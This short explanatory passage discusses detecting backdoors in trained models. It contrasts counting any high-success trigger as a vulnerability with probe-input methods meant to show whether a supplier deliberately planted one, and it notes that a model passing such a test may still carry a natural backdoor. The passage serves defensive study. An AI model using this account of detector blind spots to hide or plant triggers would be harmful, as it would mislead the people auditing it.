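Whether such an alarm is false depends on what the defender wants to know. Popovic and colleagues count any trigger with a high success rate as a vulnerability, whether deliberate or accidental. This makes sense for someone about to use the model in a car, since an attacker could exploit either kind. But an investigator who wants to know whether a supplier tampered with the model needs to distinguish deliberate triggers from accidental ones.

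Probe inputs are better suited to finding out whether someone planted a backdoor. The training models that the defender labels "clean" also have natural weaknesses, so the optimisation favours patterns whose results don't depend on weaknesses that clean and backdoored models share. For the same reason, a model that passes the test may still have a natural backdoor.
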